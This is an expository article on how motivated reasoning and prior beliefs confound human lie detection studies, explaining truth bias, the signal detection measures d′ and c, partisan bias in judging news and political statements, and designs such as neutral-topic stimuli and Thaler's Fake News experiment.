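# Motivated reasoning as a confound in lie detection research, and the use of neutral-topic stimuli to reduce it

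## How lie detection is studied, and where motivated reasoning comes in

Lie detection research measures how well people can tell lies from truths. In most experiments, participants read, hear or watch somebody making a statement and decide, without a polygraph or any other instrument, whether the statement is true or whether the speaker is honest. That decision is called a veracity judgement, the participant is the judge, and the statement, transcript or video is the stimulus. If the stimulus touches on something the judge cares about, the judge may weigh the evidence in favour of the answer they would like to be right, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The results then reflect this bias as well as any skill at spotting lies. Some researchers try to reduce the bias by using neutral-topic stimuli, which cover subjects on which judges probably have no strong belief or preference.

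A judge in a lie detection task might read a stranger's statement that she is going to a wedding on Saturday, with a few details, and have to say whether she really is. The judge has never met her and has no reason to prefer one answer. Another judge might have to say whether a politician is lying when they claim that violent crime has fallen since their party took office. This judge has probably voted for or against the party, has heard other claims about crime, and would be pleased by one answer and annoyed by the other.

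Researchers have studied lie detection using both neutral and political topics. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) used weekend plans as the topic because they are neutral and apolitical. Woon (2017) had respondents rate real statements by politicians and compared the ratings with an independent fact-checking organisation's verdicts. Both tasks count as lie detection, but a score on Woon's is much harder to interpret.

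### The standard experiment

In the usual design, senders tell truths and lies, and judges try to sort them. To score the judges, the researcher has to know which statements are lies. Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) set this up for weekend plans in *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*. They recruited people on a Thursday and Friday. Each person writing about the coming weekend picked at least one activity they planned to do and at least three they did not from a list of 31. Truth-tellers then described a real plan, while liars received some other activity and had to write as if they intended to do it. Afterwards, the researchers asked all the writers whether they had been told to lie or tell the truth, and excluded the 28 who answered incorrectly.

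The "known truth" in such a study is what the sender reports before having any reason to lie. Researchers don't check later whether a planned event, such as a wedding, took place. This seems good enough for plans, since people know best what they intend.

In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, each 52 seconds long and from a different sender. They left out studies in which the judges had special training or technical aids, or already knew the senders. Most of the remaining experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies, so a judge who guessed would get half of them right.

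Judges did slightly better than that, with a mean score of 53.98%. Group averages ranged from 31% to 73%. Judges correctly identified 61.34% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies, and they called 56.86% of all messages true.

Truth bias is this tendency to judge statements true more often than false, whatever they are about. Levine, a deception researcher, traces the term to work by McCornack and Parks in 1986. Truth bias explains most of the gap between the two percentages. A judge who always answers "true" will identify every truth and miss every lie, and will still score 50% if half of the messages are lies. Schindler and Reinhard (2015), in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, stress the same link when they predict that more suspicious judges will catch more lies. Such judges also disbelieve more truths, and are no better at telling truths from lies.

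The data also show little connection between leaning and skill. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, the share of messages that judges called true had practically no correlation with overall accuracy (r = −.008). Studies in which judges caught more lies tended to be ones in which they recognised fewer truths (r = −.53). More recently, *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* separated the contributions of judges, senders and messages in more than 45,000 judgements. Differences between judges accounted for 12% of the variation in whether they answered "lie" or "truth", but less than 0.01% of the variation in whether they were right. Judges in experiments like this therefore differ much more in how readily they answer "truth" than in how well they detect lies. A preference about the topic could easily affect that readiness.

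*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) used Bond and DePaulo's data to re-examine truth bias and the practice of making exactly half of the messages lies. The basic design is still in use. In *I Told You So!* (2026), Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer had 246 judges assess true and false autobiographical statements as audio, transcript or video. Newer figures come from individual experiments, such as *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, with autistic and non-autistic judges, and *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024), with native speakers of Arabic. The table compares these figures with the 2006 averages and with the results for judges in the weekend-plan experiment who had no help from an algorithm. Some of the newer percentages are calculated from the published counts.

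| Source | Judges | Correct overall | Truths identified | Lies identified | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo | 24,483 | 54% | 61% | 48% | 57% |
| von Schenk and colleagues | 510 | 46% | 77% | 16% | 81% |
| *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* | 394 | 52% | 69% | 36% | 67% |
| *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* | 217 | 63% | 79% | 47% | 66% |

Accuracy stays close to chance, though the Arabic-language result seems to be an exception. Some of those judges had been told which cues to attend to, so the result is not a clean estimate of unaided skill. Truth bias is larger in all three newer experiments than in the old average. Three experiments are too few to establish that it has grown over time, and each of their judges gave only one verdict, while the typical judge in the older studies gave sixteen.

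The judges of the weekend plans accused only 19% of the writers of lying, although they knew that half of the statements in the pool were lies and stood to earn £0.50 for a correct answer. They may have held back partly because an accusation could cost the writer a £2 bonus. Accusing somebody is awkward even without money at stake. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) observe that saying you have seen someone lie more or less brands that person a liar, and that a hasty moral judgement reflects on whoever makes it. Schindler and Reinhard distinguish two errors, disbelieving an honest person and believing a liar. The first is usually worse among friends, but the second may be worse for a police officer. Schindler and Reinhard cite studies in which police officers leaned towards "lie".

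Street (2013), in *Lie Detection*, offers a different explanation of truth bias, one that doesn't depend on social consequences. Speakers' behaviour reveals little about whether they are lying, so judges rely on what they know about the situation, and in most situations people tell the truth. On this view, truth bias is a best guess, and it should reverse when judges expect lies.

### False, insincere, or a lie

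If violent crime has risen and the politician's claim is therefore false, the politician still may not have lied, because they may have misread the figures or trusted a bad briefing. A lie requires that the speaker believes the statement to be false and means others to accept it. Someone who is mistaken about the facts can even try to lie and say something true by accident. A judge who is fairly sure that a speaker was insincere may also hold back from calling the statement a lie.

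With weekend plans, the first two questions have the same answer. The stranger knows whether she intends to go to a wedding, so if her statement is false, she is lying. But a politician can believe a false statement, and a fact-check bears only on the first question, whether the statement is true. Woon's respondents rated the veracity of politicians' statements, and their ratings generally tracked the fact-checkers' evaluations. This directly shows that people, taken together, can tell true political statements from false ones. Woon describes it as evidence that political lie detection is possible, but respondents could have relied on their knowledge of politics, without any insight into whether a given politician was sincere.

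The distinction matters for bias too, because a partisan can excuse a politician in two ways. A sympathetic listener may deny that the statement was false by dismissing the fact-check as fake news, or accept that it was false but decide that the politician did not realise it. Carnegie Mellon University describes five studies in which participants learned about a Democratic or Republican politician whose public statements a fact-checking outlet had called false. The researchers found that partisans often disagreed about how acceptable the falsehoods were, beyond what differences in their use of these two excuses would explain. If an experiment asks only "did this politician lie?", the researcher cannot tell whether a supporter's "no" reflects a belief about the topic, such as crime, a belief about the politician's state of mind, or reluctance to condemn someone on their own side.

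### Wishes and prior beliefs

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion.

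In her account, both kinds of goal influence reasoning by affecting which memories, rules and strategies people use. With an accuracy goal, people use those they consider most appropriate. In experiments she reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgements to others took more care and relied less on first impressions, though some biases persisted whatever the incentive to be accurate. With a directional goal, people use those that seem most likely to lead to the conclusion they want. Someone who wants to believe that they will do well academically may recall past successes more readily than past failures, and still feel objective.

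Kunda also argues that people cannot believe whatever they please, because they need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they often give in when the evidence against them is strong. This suggests, although she does not draw the implication herself, that veracity judgements are especially vulnerable to motivated reasoning. A message of less than a minute, on which most judges perform close to chance, offers so little evidence that almost any verdict is easy to justify.

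A wish differs from a prior belief, which is what the judge thought before seeing the stimulus, though the two often occur together. A supporter of the governing party may want the claim about falling crime to be true while suspecting, from what she has read, that crime has risen. Somebody with no interest in politics may have seen the official figures and believe the claim without caring whether it is true. Definitions in the current literature tend not to separate wishes from prior beliefs clearly. Saks and Borgida (2026), in *How People Reason About Stare Decisis*, a study of attitudes to legal precedent, describe the alternative to accuracy motivation as seeking out and interpreting information in line with one's prior beliefs and worldview. That wording barely distinguishes a person who trusts a belief because it has served well from one who protects it because giving it up would hurt.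 Kunda's definition does distinguish them, since only the second person has a preference about the outcome.

In the 1970s, critics argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motives. In their view, people reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions were more plausible given what they already believed. The same objection applies to nearly any experiment in which partisans believe their own side.

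Reluctance to accuse someone of lying is also a preference about the answer, but it favors speakers in general, whatever they are talking about, so it appears in the results as truth bias. The motivated reasoning at issue in political lie detection depends on what is said, making a judge more trusting of some statements and less trusting of others.

### When a wish or a belief becomes a confound

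A confound is a factor that varies along with what a study is meant to measure, so that its effect can be mistaken for the thing measured. Whether a prior belief is a confound therefore depends on the study's aim. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) created an incentive that predicted lying and told judges about it. Those judges detected lies almost perfectly. They relied on background information, as anyone trying to find out the truth should when it is available. Such knowledge is part of the skill if the aim is to measure how well people find out the truth by any means, but it is a confound if the aim is to measure how well they detect a lie from the statement itself or the speaker's manner. A wish is harder to count as skill under either aim, because wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is.

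A made-up example shows how much motivated reasoning can distort accuracy scores. Judges from parties A and B assess twenty political statements, ten true and ten false. Seven of the true statements favour party A and three favour party B, while three of the false statements favour party A and seven favour party B. None of the judges can detect lies, and each answers "true" to statements that favour their own party and "false" to the rest. The judges from party A get 14 of the 20 right, or 70%, which would rank them with the best groups in Bond and DePaulo's collection. The judges from party B follow the same rule and get 30%. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that party A's supporters are unusually good at detecting lies.

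Balancing the set, so that each party has five true and five false statements in its favour, removes the gap between the parties, and both now score 50%, but the scores are still distorted. Suppose a judge who would get 60% right on skill alone judges half of the statements that way and answers the other half by party. Her expected score falls to 55%, which halves her measured advantage over chance. The arithmetic is the same whether judges answer by party out of sincere belief or wishful thinking. Percentage correct doesn't distinguish these two causes from each other or from skill, so researchers use two other measures, d′ and c, to score skill and leaning separately.

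## How a preference shifts a truth judgement

Both measures come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from background noise, which Green and Swets set out in 1966. It applies to any task with two classes of stimuli and two possible answers. For veracity judgements, true statements are the signal. A judge who calls a true statement true scores a hit, and a judge who calls a false statement true makes a false alarm. Rejecting a true statement is a miss, and rejecting a false one is a correct rejection. Their rates add no information, because a judge who accepts 70% of the true statements must have missed the other 30%.

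### From two percentages to d′ and c

The theory assumes that the judge's impression of how true each statement is falls somewhere on a scale. True statements seem truer on average, but impressions vary a lot, so some false statements seem truer than some true ones. The judge has a cut-off on this scale and answers "true" to everything above it. In the simplest version of the model, the impressions from true statements and from false statements form two bell curves of the same width.

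Truth sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is the judge's cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Nobody can observe either directly, but researchers can work them out from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, FA:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes roughly +1 and 16% roughly −1. A judge who guesses accepts true and false statements equally often, so her d′ is zero however often she answers "true". c is negative for a judge who answers "true" readily and positive for one who is reluctant to.

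Truth bias is therefore a negative c. Bond and DePaulo's averages (a hit rate of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 52%) give a d′ of about 0.23 and a c of about −0.17. These values are rough because figures averaged over many judges don't convert exactly. The judges of the weekend plans were much more biased towards answering "true", with a c of about −0.87, and their d′ of about −0.26 was a little worse than guessing.

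### Why a preference need not lower d′

Suppose a judge needs a weaker impression of truth to accept congruent statements than incongruent ones. She will accept more congruent statements, which can look like insight when they are true and gullibility when they are false. If her cut-off for congruent statements falls by half a standard deviation, z(H) and z(FA) both rise by 0.5, so their difference, d′, doesn't change, while c falls by 0.5. Partisan bias is c for incongruent statements minus c for congruent ones.

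A preference might also lower d′, for example if the judge stops reading carefully once she likes where a statement is heading. That would be a separate effect, and an experiment could find either without the other.

The model also predicts the same answers if the judge keeps a single cut-off but congruent statements, both true and false, seem truer to her. A "lower threshold" therefore only describes her answers, and she may not know that she treats the two sides differently.

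A judge with d′ = 1 might have a threshold c of −0.5 for congruent statements and +0.5 for incongruent ones. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. For congruent statements, z(H) is 1 and z(FA) is 0, so she accepts 84% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. For incongruent statements, z(H) is 0 and z(FA) is −1, so she accepts 50% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones.

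In a set with equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, she gets 67% right, while an unbiased judge with the same d′ would get 69%. The bias lowers her overall accuracy by only about two percentage points, even though it makes her three times as likely to believe a falsehood that favours her own side as one that favours the other.

Her preference distorts her score most when the set is uneven. The table shows her scores on sets that differ only in which statements favour her side. The second and third rows use the seven-to-three split from the earlier example of parties A and B.

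| Statements that favour the judge's side | Correct | d′ for the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the true, half of the false | 67% | 0.88 |
| 70% of the true, 30% of the false | 74% | 1.28 |
| 30% of the true, 70% of the false | 60% | 0.52 |
| All of the true, none of the false | 84% | 2.00 |
| None of the true, all of the false | 50% | 0.00 |

Her real d′ is 1 throughout. An experimenter could make her look highly accurate or no better than chance by choosing the statements, and computing d′ instead of percentage correct would not prevent this. In the last two rows, the formula adds her bias to her sensitivity (1 + 1) or subtracts it (1 − 1). Even the balanced set understates her d′ a little, because it combines answers she gave under two different thresholds.

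The overall c is zero in every row because her two leanings cancel, so a researcher who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that she had no bias. The researcher has to compute d′ and c separately for congruent and incongruent statements, which requires true and false statements of both kinds.

*Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* had a mild version of this problem. More of the false items in its larger stimulus set favoured Republicans, so a Republican with ordinary partisan bias would have made more false alarms and looked less discerning. The researchers report that the results replicated with an equated set, so the imbalance probably doesn't explain the difference between the parties.

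### How large the shift is

*Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,423 American Democrats and Republicans. Each participant read 60 political headlines, 15 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. In the first three experiments, about half of the participants judged whether each headline was true, and the rest said whether they would share it. In the fourth, all participants said whether they would share each headline, and about half first judged whether it was true.

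The headlines appeared without their sources. Many earlier experiments had paired false stories with dubious outlets and true stories with mainstream ones, so participants could do well just by recognising the outlet.

The 289 people who gave veracity judgements in the fourth experiment told true headlines from false ones about equally well whether the headlines were congruent (d′ = 0.58) or incongruent (d′ = 0.55). But their thresholds for judging a headline true were far apart, at −0.23 for congruent headlines and +0.57 for incongruent ones. A judge with these values would accept 70% of true and 48% of false congruent headlines, but only 38% of true and 20% of false incongruent ones, so she would believe false headlines that suited her side more often than true ones that suited the other side.

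The other experiments produced the same pattern. Gawronski and colleagues report the size of the bias as partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation an effect accounts for after setting other effects aside. By convention, 0.14 is large, and the four values for veracity judgements were 0.59, 0.43, 0.50 and 0.52. Partisan bias was also large when participants decided what to share, but d′ was close to zero, so a question about sharing is a poor substitute for a veracity judgement.

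These figures probably show partisan bias near its strongest. The researchers kept only headlines that pilot participants on both sides had rated as clearly slanted, and dropped true headlines that seemed too widely known. Less slanted headlines would presumably bring the thresholds closer together, and better-known true headlines would raise d′.

People who were better at telling true headlines from false ones were no less partisan. The correlation between overall d′ and partisan bias ranged from −0.02 to 0.17 across the experiments. Gawronski and colleagues also tested whether truth sensitivity or partisan bias better predicts who believes false headlines. Since d′ and c are both calculated from the false-alarm rate, they would correlate with it automatically, so the researchers computed them from half of the headlines and predicted false alarms on the other half. In the combined data,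 the standardised coefficients for partisan bias were 0.38 and 0.44 for congruent falsehoods and −0.40 and −0.34 for incongruent ones. The coefficients for truth sensitivity were all within about 0.10 of zero.

Measuring individuals this way takes a fair number of judgements. A judge who accepts all 15 headlines of one kind has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite, so Gawronski and colleagues replace it with 1 − 1/(2 × 15), or about 97%. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses the same correction with 20 headlines of each kind. In lie detection experiments where each judge gives a single verdict, researchers can't compute d′ or c for individuals, only for whole groups.

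### When politics outweighs truth

In the model, a judge accepts congruent falsehoods more often than incongruent truths when the gap between her thresholds exceeds her d′. In the worked example, both equal 1, and she accepts each kind of statement half the time. In the fourth experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, the gap was 0.80 and d′ was less than 0.60.

In *When Politics Trumps Truth*, Schwalbe, Joseff and colleagues measured this effect directly with headlines about Donald Trump. They took 12 real headlines from reputable news sources and invented 12 fake ones, some plausible and some outlandish. Half of each set favoured Trump. Participants rated how likely each story was to be true, from 1 to 5. The researchers explored the data from one sample of 632 people and then tested their hypotheses on another sample of 1,176, though some people in both samples saw only real news.

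In the second sample, Trump's supporters and opponents rated real headlines 0.51 points higher than fake ones, but politically congruent headlines 1.17 points higher than incongruent ones. They therefore rated fake congruent headlines 0.65 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, higher than real incongruent ones, which Schwalbe and colleagues call a concordance-over-truth bias. In a model that estimated both effects together, political concordance had 2.2 times the effect of truth. When the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as "true", the thresholds for judging congruent and incongruent headlines true were 0.70 apart. This was about twice the average d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished real headlines from fake ones, which was 0.34.

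The 63 people in the first sample who neither supported nor opposed Trump rated pro-Trump and anti-Trump headlines almost identically (2.51 and 2.52), so it is unlikely that either kind was more believable in itself.

However, the ratio of 2.2 depends heavily on the fakes, and it reflects the 24 headlines used as much as the people who read them. In the first sample, real headlines scored 0.84 points higher than the outlandish fakes but only 0.14 points higher than the plausible ones. The ratio would have been much larger with only plausible fakes and smaller with only outlandish ones.

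Judging political statements is closer to lie detection than judging headlines, because a statement has a speaker who could be lying. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023) showed judges 30 statements by Argentine politicians, each with the politician's name and photograph. The fact-checking organisation Chequeado had found half of them true and half false. A separate group rated how well each statement fitted the views of left-wing and right-wing voters. Among the 1,353 judges, c fell by 0.66 for every standard deviation by which a statement fitted the judge's own side better. That is a large shift, but the researchers had sought out polarised people, partly by posting invitations in the comment sections of news websites. Like Woon's respondents, these judges assessed whether the statements were true,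 not whether the politicians were sincere.

Preferences can also shift truth judgements on topics outside party politics. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* cites work by Nahon and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccines. In that work, the gap between people's thresholds for accepting pro-vaccine and anti-vaccine statements predicted their susceptibility to misinformation better than their sensitivity did.

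### Older judges

The gap between thresholds also varies with the judge's age. Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, studied 697 people in Brazil and 1,716 in the United States around the 2022 elections. Older participants showed more partisan bias in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. Measures of cognitive reflection did not account for the link between age and partisan sharing. Age did not reliably predict how well participants told true political news from false.

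In CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025), Van Boven says older adults were more sceptical of news that favoured the other side and tended to assume news flattering their own candidate was true. One false headline in the American set was about the Pope endorsing Trump. The university also writes that people become more partisan as they get older, but the data can't establish this because studies at a single point in time can't separate ageing from belonging to an older generation.

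Other evidence on age is mixed. In the second sample of Schwalbe and colleagues, the concordance-over-truth bias rose slightly with age, from 0.41 standard deviations among people under 36 to 0.51 among those over 55. In the first sample, it was strongest among the middle-aged. On sensitivity, the Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that Ben Lyons ran survey experiments with about 10,000 respondents and found people over 60 about as sceptical of false headlines as younger people. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) pooled 31 American experiments in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* and found that older adults were better than younger adults at distinguishing true from false news.

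If older judges have a wider gap between thresholds, an uneven set of political statements will distort their scores more than younger judges' scores. A researcher could then easily mistake this distortion for an effect of age on the ability to detect lies.

### Lazy or biased?

The main rival explanation for belief in false news is that people don't think hard enough. In their 2019 paper *Lazy, not biased*, Pennycook and Rand argue that shallow thinking leads people to accept false stories and reject true ones, whichever side the stories favour. Much of the evidence comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people answer ten. People who do well on the test tend to be better at telling real news from fake.

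Pennycook and Rand also dismiss partisan bias as an explanation, because people are, if anything, slightly better at telling true from false when the news favours their own side. They argue that people would be worse at it if partisanship impaired their judgement.

Gawronski and colleagues object that this argument relies on d′, when bias appears in c. The objection seems right. By Pennycook and Rand's standard, the judge in the worked example has no partisan bias, because her d′ is 1 for both sides, yet she believes half of the falsehoods that suit her and a sixth of those that don't. Batailler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's 2019 data with separate estimates of d′ and c, and found support for both positions. People with higher reflection scores had a higher d′, and thresholds were much lower for congruent news than for incongruent news. Reflection scores were unrelated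 to the size of that difference in thresholds.

Researchers still disagree about the definition. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* introduces a measure of bias, b′, that compares d′ for congruent and incongruent items. The judge in the example would again show no bias on this measure. It could help researchers study whether people reason less well about unwelcome claims, but it would miss the main problem for lie detection, because a gap between thresholds alone can produce every distorted score in the table above.

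Experiments that manipulate how people think are consistent with Batailler's reanalysis. In their second experiment, Gawronski and colleagues told some participants to give their initial reaction within seven seconds and others to read carefully and take their time. Among those judging truth, careful reading raised d′ slightly (partial eta squared of 0.02) but did not significantly change partisan bias, which itself had an effect size of 0.43. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, hurried participants were worse at telling true from false news, but their overall tendency to answer "false" did not change, and the influence of ideological congruence was largely stable. In Sultan and colleagues' pooled data, analytical thinking was also associated with better discrimination, and congruence with a greater tendency to answer "true".

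The two accounts are therefore mostly compatible. In the worked example, the judge believes 50% of congruent falsehoods. If harder thinking raised her d′ from 1 to 1.5 without changing her thresholds, she would believe 40%. If she lost her bias but kept her d′ of 1, she would believe 31%. With both changes, she would believe 23%.

Across a balanced set, though, her bias raises the share of falsehoods she believes only from 31% to 33%, because she rejects almost as many extra falsehoods from the other side as she accepts from her own. Pennycook and Rand could therefore be right that partisanship does little to explain how much false news people believe in such experiments, even though it has a lot to do with which false news they believe. Outside the laboratory, these effects would not cancel out for a person who mostly sees news that favours their own side.

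Studies disagree about whether reflective people are more partisan in their judgements. Batailler and colleagues found no link, and Perez Santangelo and Solovey found a positive link too small to be reliable. But in the second sample of Schwalbe and colleagues, the thresholds of people with high reflection scores were about 0.81 apart, against 0.60 for people with low scores. A press release on idw, a German science news service, reports the same tendency in the 31 pooled experiments. Perhaps reflective people are better at finding reasons to believe what suits them, or perhaps they follow politics more closely and have firmer beliefs to begin with. Either way, there is little reason to expect that telling judges to think harder will remove partisan bias from a lie detection experiment.

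### A threshold is not a motive

None of these results proves that a preference shifted anyone's threshold, because prior beliefs could have had the same effect. If a judge expects a proportion p of a given kind of statement to be true, and considers both kinds of error equally bad, her best threshold under the model is c = −ln[p/(1 − p)]/d′. The thresholds in the worked example are the best ones for a judge who expects 62% of congruent statements and 38% of incongruent ones to be true.

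Expecting about 53% of statements to be true in one case and 42% in the other would be enough to justify the thresholds in the fourth experiment by Gawronski and colleagues. When d′ is low, a statement provides little evidence of its truth, so a small difference in expectation justifies a large difference in threshold. Lie detection is an extreme case. With a d′ of 0.23, as in Bond and DePaulo's averages, a judge who expected 53% of statements to be true should set her threshold at about −0.5.

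Gawronski and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two explanations in their third experiment. Before judging the headlines, some participants explained why their most important personal value mattered to them, and others described a time when they had failed to live up to it. If people reject unwelcome headlines to protect their self-image, those who had just recalled a failure should show more partisan bias. If people reject them because they trust their existing beliefs, the bias should be greater among participants who felt more confident after this task.

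The writing task changed confidence and how participants felt about themselves, but partisan bias was about the same in the two groups. In an exploratory analysis of the veracity judgements, more confident people showed more partisan bias (a standardised coefficient of 0.17), as the belief explanation predicts. People who felt better about themselves showed slightly less (−0.11), as the motivational explanation predicts, but this second result was not statistically significant. The two processes may have cancelled each other out, or the writing task may have been too weak to affect either. A cleaner test needs judges who belong to a side but have no prior beliefs about it, such as members of randomly assigned teams.

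## Telling a motive from a prior belief

A judge who doubts a surprising claim may be reasoning well. If a stranger says that it snowed in Cairo last July, most people will doubt it because of what they know about the weather there, even if they have no wish for it to be false. A partisan who rejects an unwelcome political statement may also have read things that make it improbable. Psychologists call this explanation differential knowledge, meaning that partisans judge differently because they have learned different things. To distinguish it from motivated reasoning, an experiment has to separate what people want to be true from what they already think is true, since the two usually go together.

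### When two people should disagree about a source

Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, can be used to show how much people can disagree honestly. Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that violent crime has fallen, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. A commentator neither of them knows announces that it has fallen. Both initially think the commentator is equally likely to be someone who always tells the truth or someone who always states the opposite.

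A truthful commentator would announce a fall only if crime had fallen, which Anna considers 80% likely. A lying one would announce a fall only if it had not, which she considers 20% likely. Her probability that the commentator is truthful is therefore

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

For Ben, the 0.8 and the 0.2 swap places, and the result is 0.2. Anna and Ben heard the same words and began with the same opinion of the speaker, yet Anna should now think he is probably honest and Ben should think he is probably lying. A commentator who always lies is unrealistic, but a milder assumption gives a similar result. If untruthful commentators announce a rise or a fall at random, the probability that the speaker is honest is 62% for Anna and 29% for Ben.

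If Anna supports the governing party and Ben opposes it, a researcher who saw only their verdicts would record partisan bias, even though neither of them let a wish affect their verdict.

### Designs that change more than the motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that two standard experimental designs have this problem. In one, which they call Outcome Switching, researchers describe the same study methods to all participants but tell some that the study reached a politically welcome conclusion and others that it reached an unwelcome one. In the other, Party Cues, participants read the same information with an endorsement from either their own side or the opposing side. Random assignment is supposed to ensure that only the motive differs between the groups, but the treatments also change which prior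 beliefs are relevant. Someone with good reason to think that gun control saves lives also has reason to suspect a flaw in a study that finds otherwise, and someone who trusts a party's judgement learns something about a policy from the party's support for it. These designs therefore violate excludability, the assumption that the treatment affects the outcome only through the factor under study.

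The problem affects a lot of evidence. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) discusses a meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues of 51 such experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In one well-known example, liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, depending on whether the researchers described the protest as pro-life or pro-gay-rights. Participants may have wanted their own side to look good, or they may have expected one group of protesters to behave better than the other.

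In one study, people who could correctly interpret a set of figures about skin cream did worse when the same figures challenged their views on gun control. Williams points out that this could be belief bias, a tendency to find an argument more valid when its conclusion seems true. Belief bias occurs even with conclusions that nobody has any reason to hope for or fear, such as "Mice are insects".

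One response is to measure prior beliefs and adjust for them. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, could do this because party and belief overlap only partly. They cite a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans accepted that human activity contributes at least somewhat to global warming, while 8% of moderate Democrats did not. Their participants rated six arguments, three supporting human-caused warming and three opposing it. Some participants had to answer within 28 seconds while holding a pattern of dots in memory, which left little room for careful thought. The others had no time limit or memory task.

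The unhurried participants followed their own prior beliefs about climate change more closely. Once the researchers had accounted for those beliefs, thinking did not increase the influence of party, as it should have if people use reasoning to defend their party. *Bayesian or biased?* compared participants' beliefs after new information with the beliefs implied by Bayes' theorem. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to the Bayesian beliefs, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased.

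Both studies are evidence against the idea that people think hard to protect their party. They are less informative about whether a preference affects judgement at all, since it could do so quickly and without much thought. Adjusting for prior beliefs is also a problem if somebody came to doubt climate change partly because they wanted to, because the adjustment then removes the effect of that earlier wish along with the effect of honest learning. Williams replies that some people may well have formed their beliefs this way, but that experiments that begin after the beliefs have formed cannot establish it.

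### A message that carries no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler (2022) neutralised prior beliefs without having to adjust for them by building each message around the participant's own starting belief. One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Thaler expected Republicans to prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one.

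A participant first gave the median of her beliefs, the number that she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. If she answered 50, she then saw a message that the answer was greater than 50 or a message that it was less than 50. A computer had randomly picked the source of the message, which was either True News, whose messages were always correct, or Fake News, whose messages were always wrong. She did not know which source it had picked. Finally, she rated the chance that the message came from True News, from 0 to 10 out of 10.

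By her own estimate, there is a 50% chance that the answer is greater than 50. True News would send "greater than" if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50, so she should think both are equally likely to send it. The message is therefore no evidence of which source sent it, and the same is true of "less than". This reasoning also applies to a Republican who guessed 56, if his message is about whether the answer is above or below 56. Although the two disagree about crime, neither should change their opinion of the source after a message based on their own guess. Anna and Ben, by contrast, disagreed about the commentator because they had given different odds to his claim.

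Thaler describes the participant's reasoning with an equation:

logit P(T | x) = logit p + log[P(x | T) / P(x | F)] + φ[m(T, x) − m(F, x)]

Here x is the message, T and F stand for a true and a fake source, and p is the participant's initial probability that the source is true. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The function m measures how attractive the participant finds the idea that the source is true or fake, given the message. The number φ is her susceptibility to such motives, which is zero for someone who follows Bayes' theorem.

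In this experiment, both probabilities in the second term are one half, so the term is log 1, which is zero. With φ also at zero, only logit p remains, and a Bayesian gives the same rating whichever message she sees. A susceptible participant who would like the murder rate to be high gives "greater than" a higher rating than "less than". Ordinary errors such as holding too firmly to an initial view of the sources, or giving evidence too little weight, cannot produce this difference, because they in effect multiply the first or second term by a constant, which changes the ratings of both messages equally.

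Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 1,300 people who completed it, 987 passed checks of attention and comprehension, and 897 of these preferred one party to the other. These 897 answered questions on nine political topics, including climate change, refugees and gun laws. On average, they rated pro-party messages 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than anti-party messages. Their average rating across all messages was about 57%, so pro-party messages averaged roughly 62% and anti-party messages 53%. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics, and it was larger among people who felt more strongly about the parties. A replication a year later, with 1,050 new participants, confirmed the main results.

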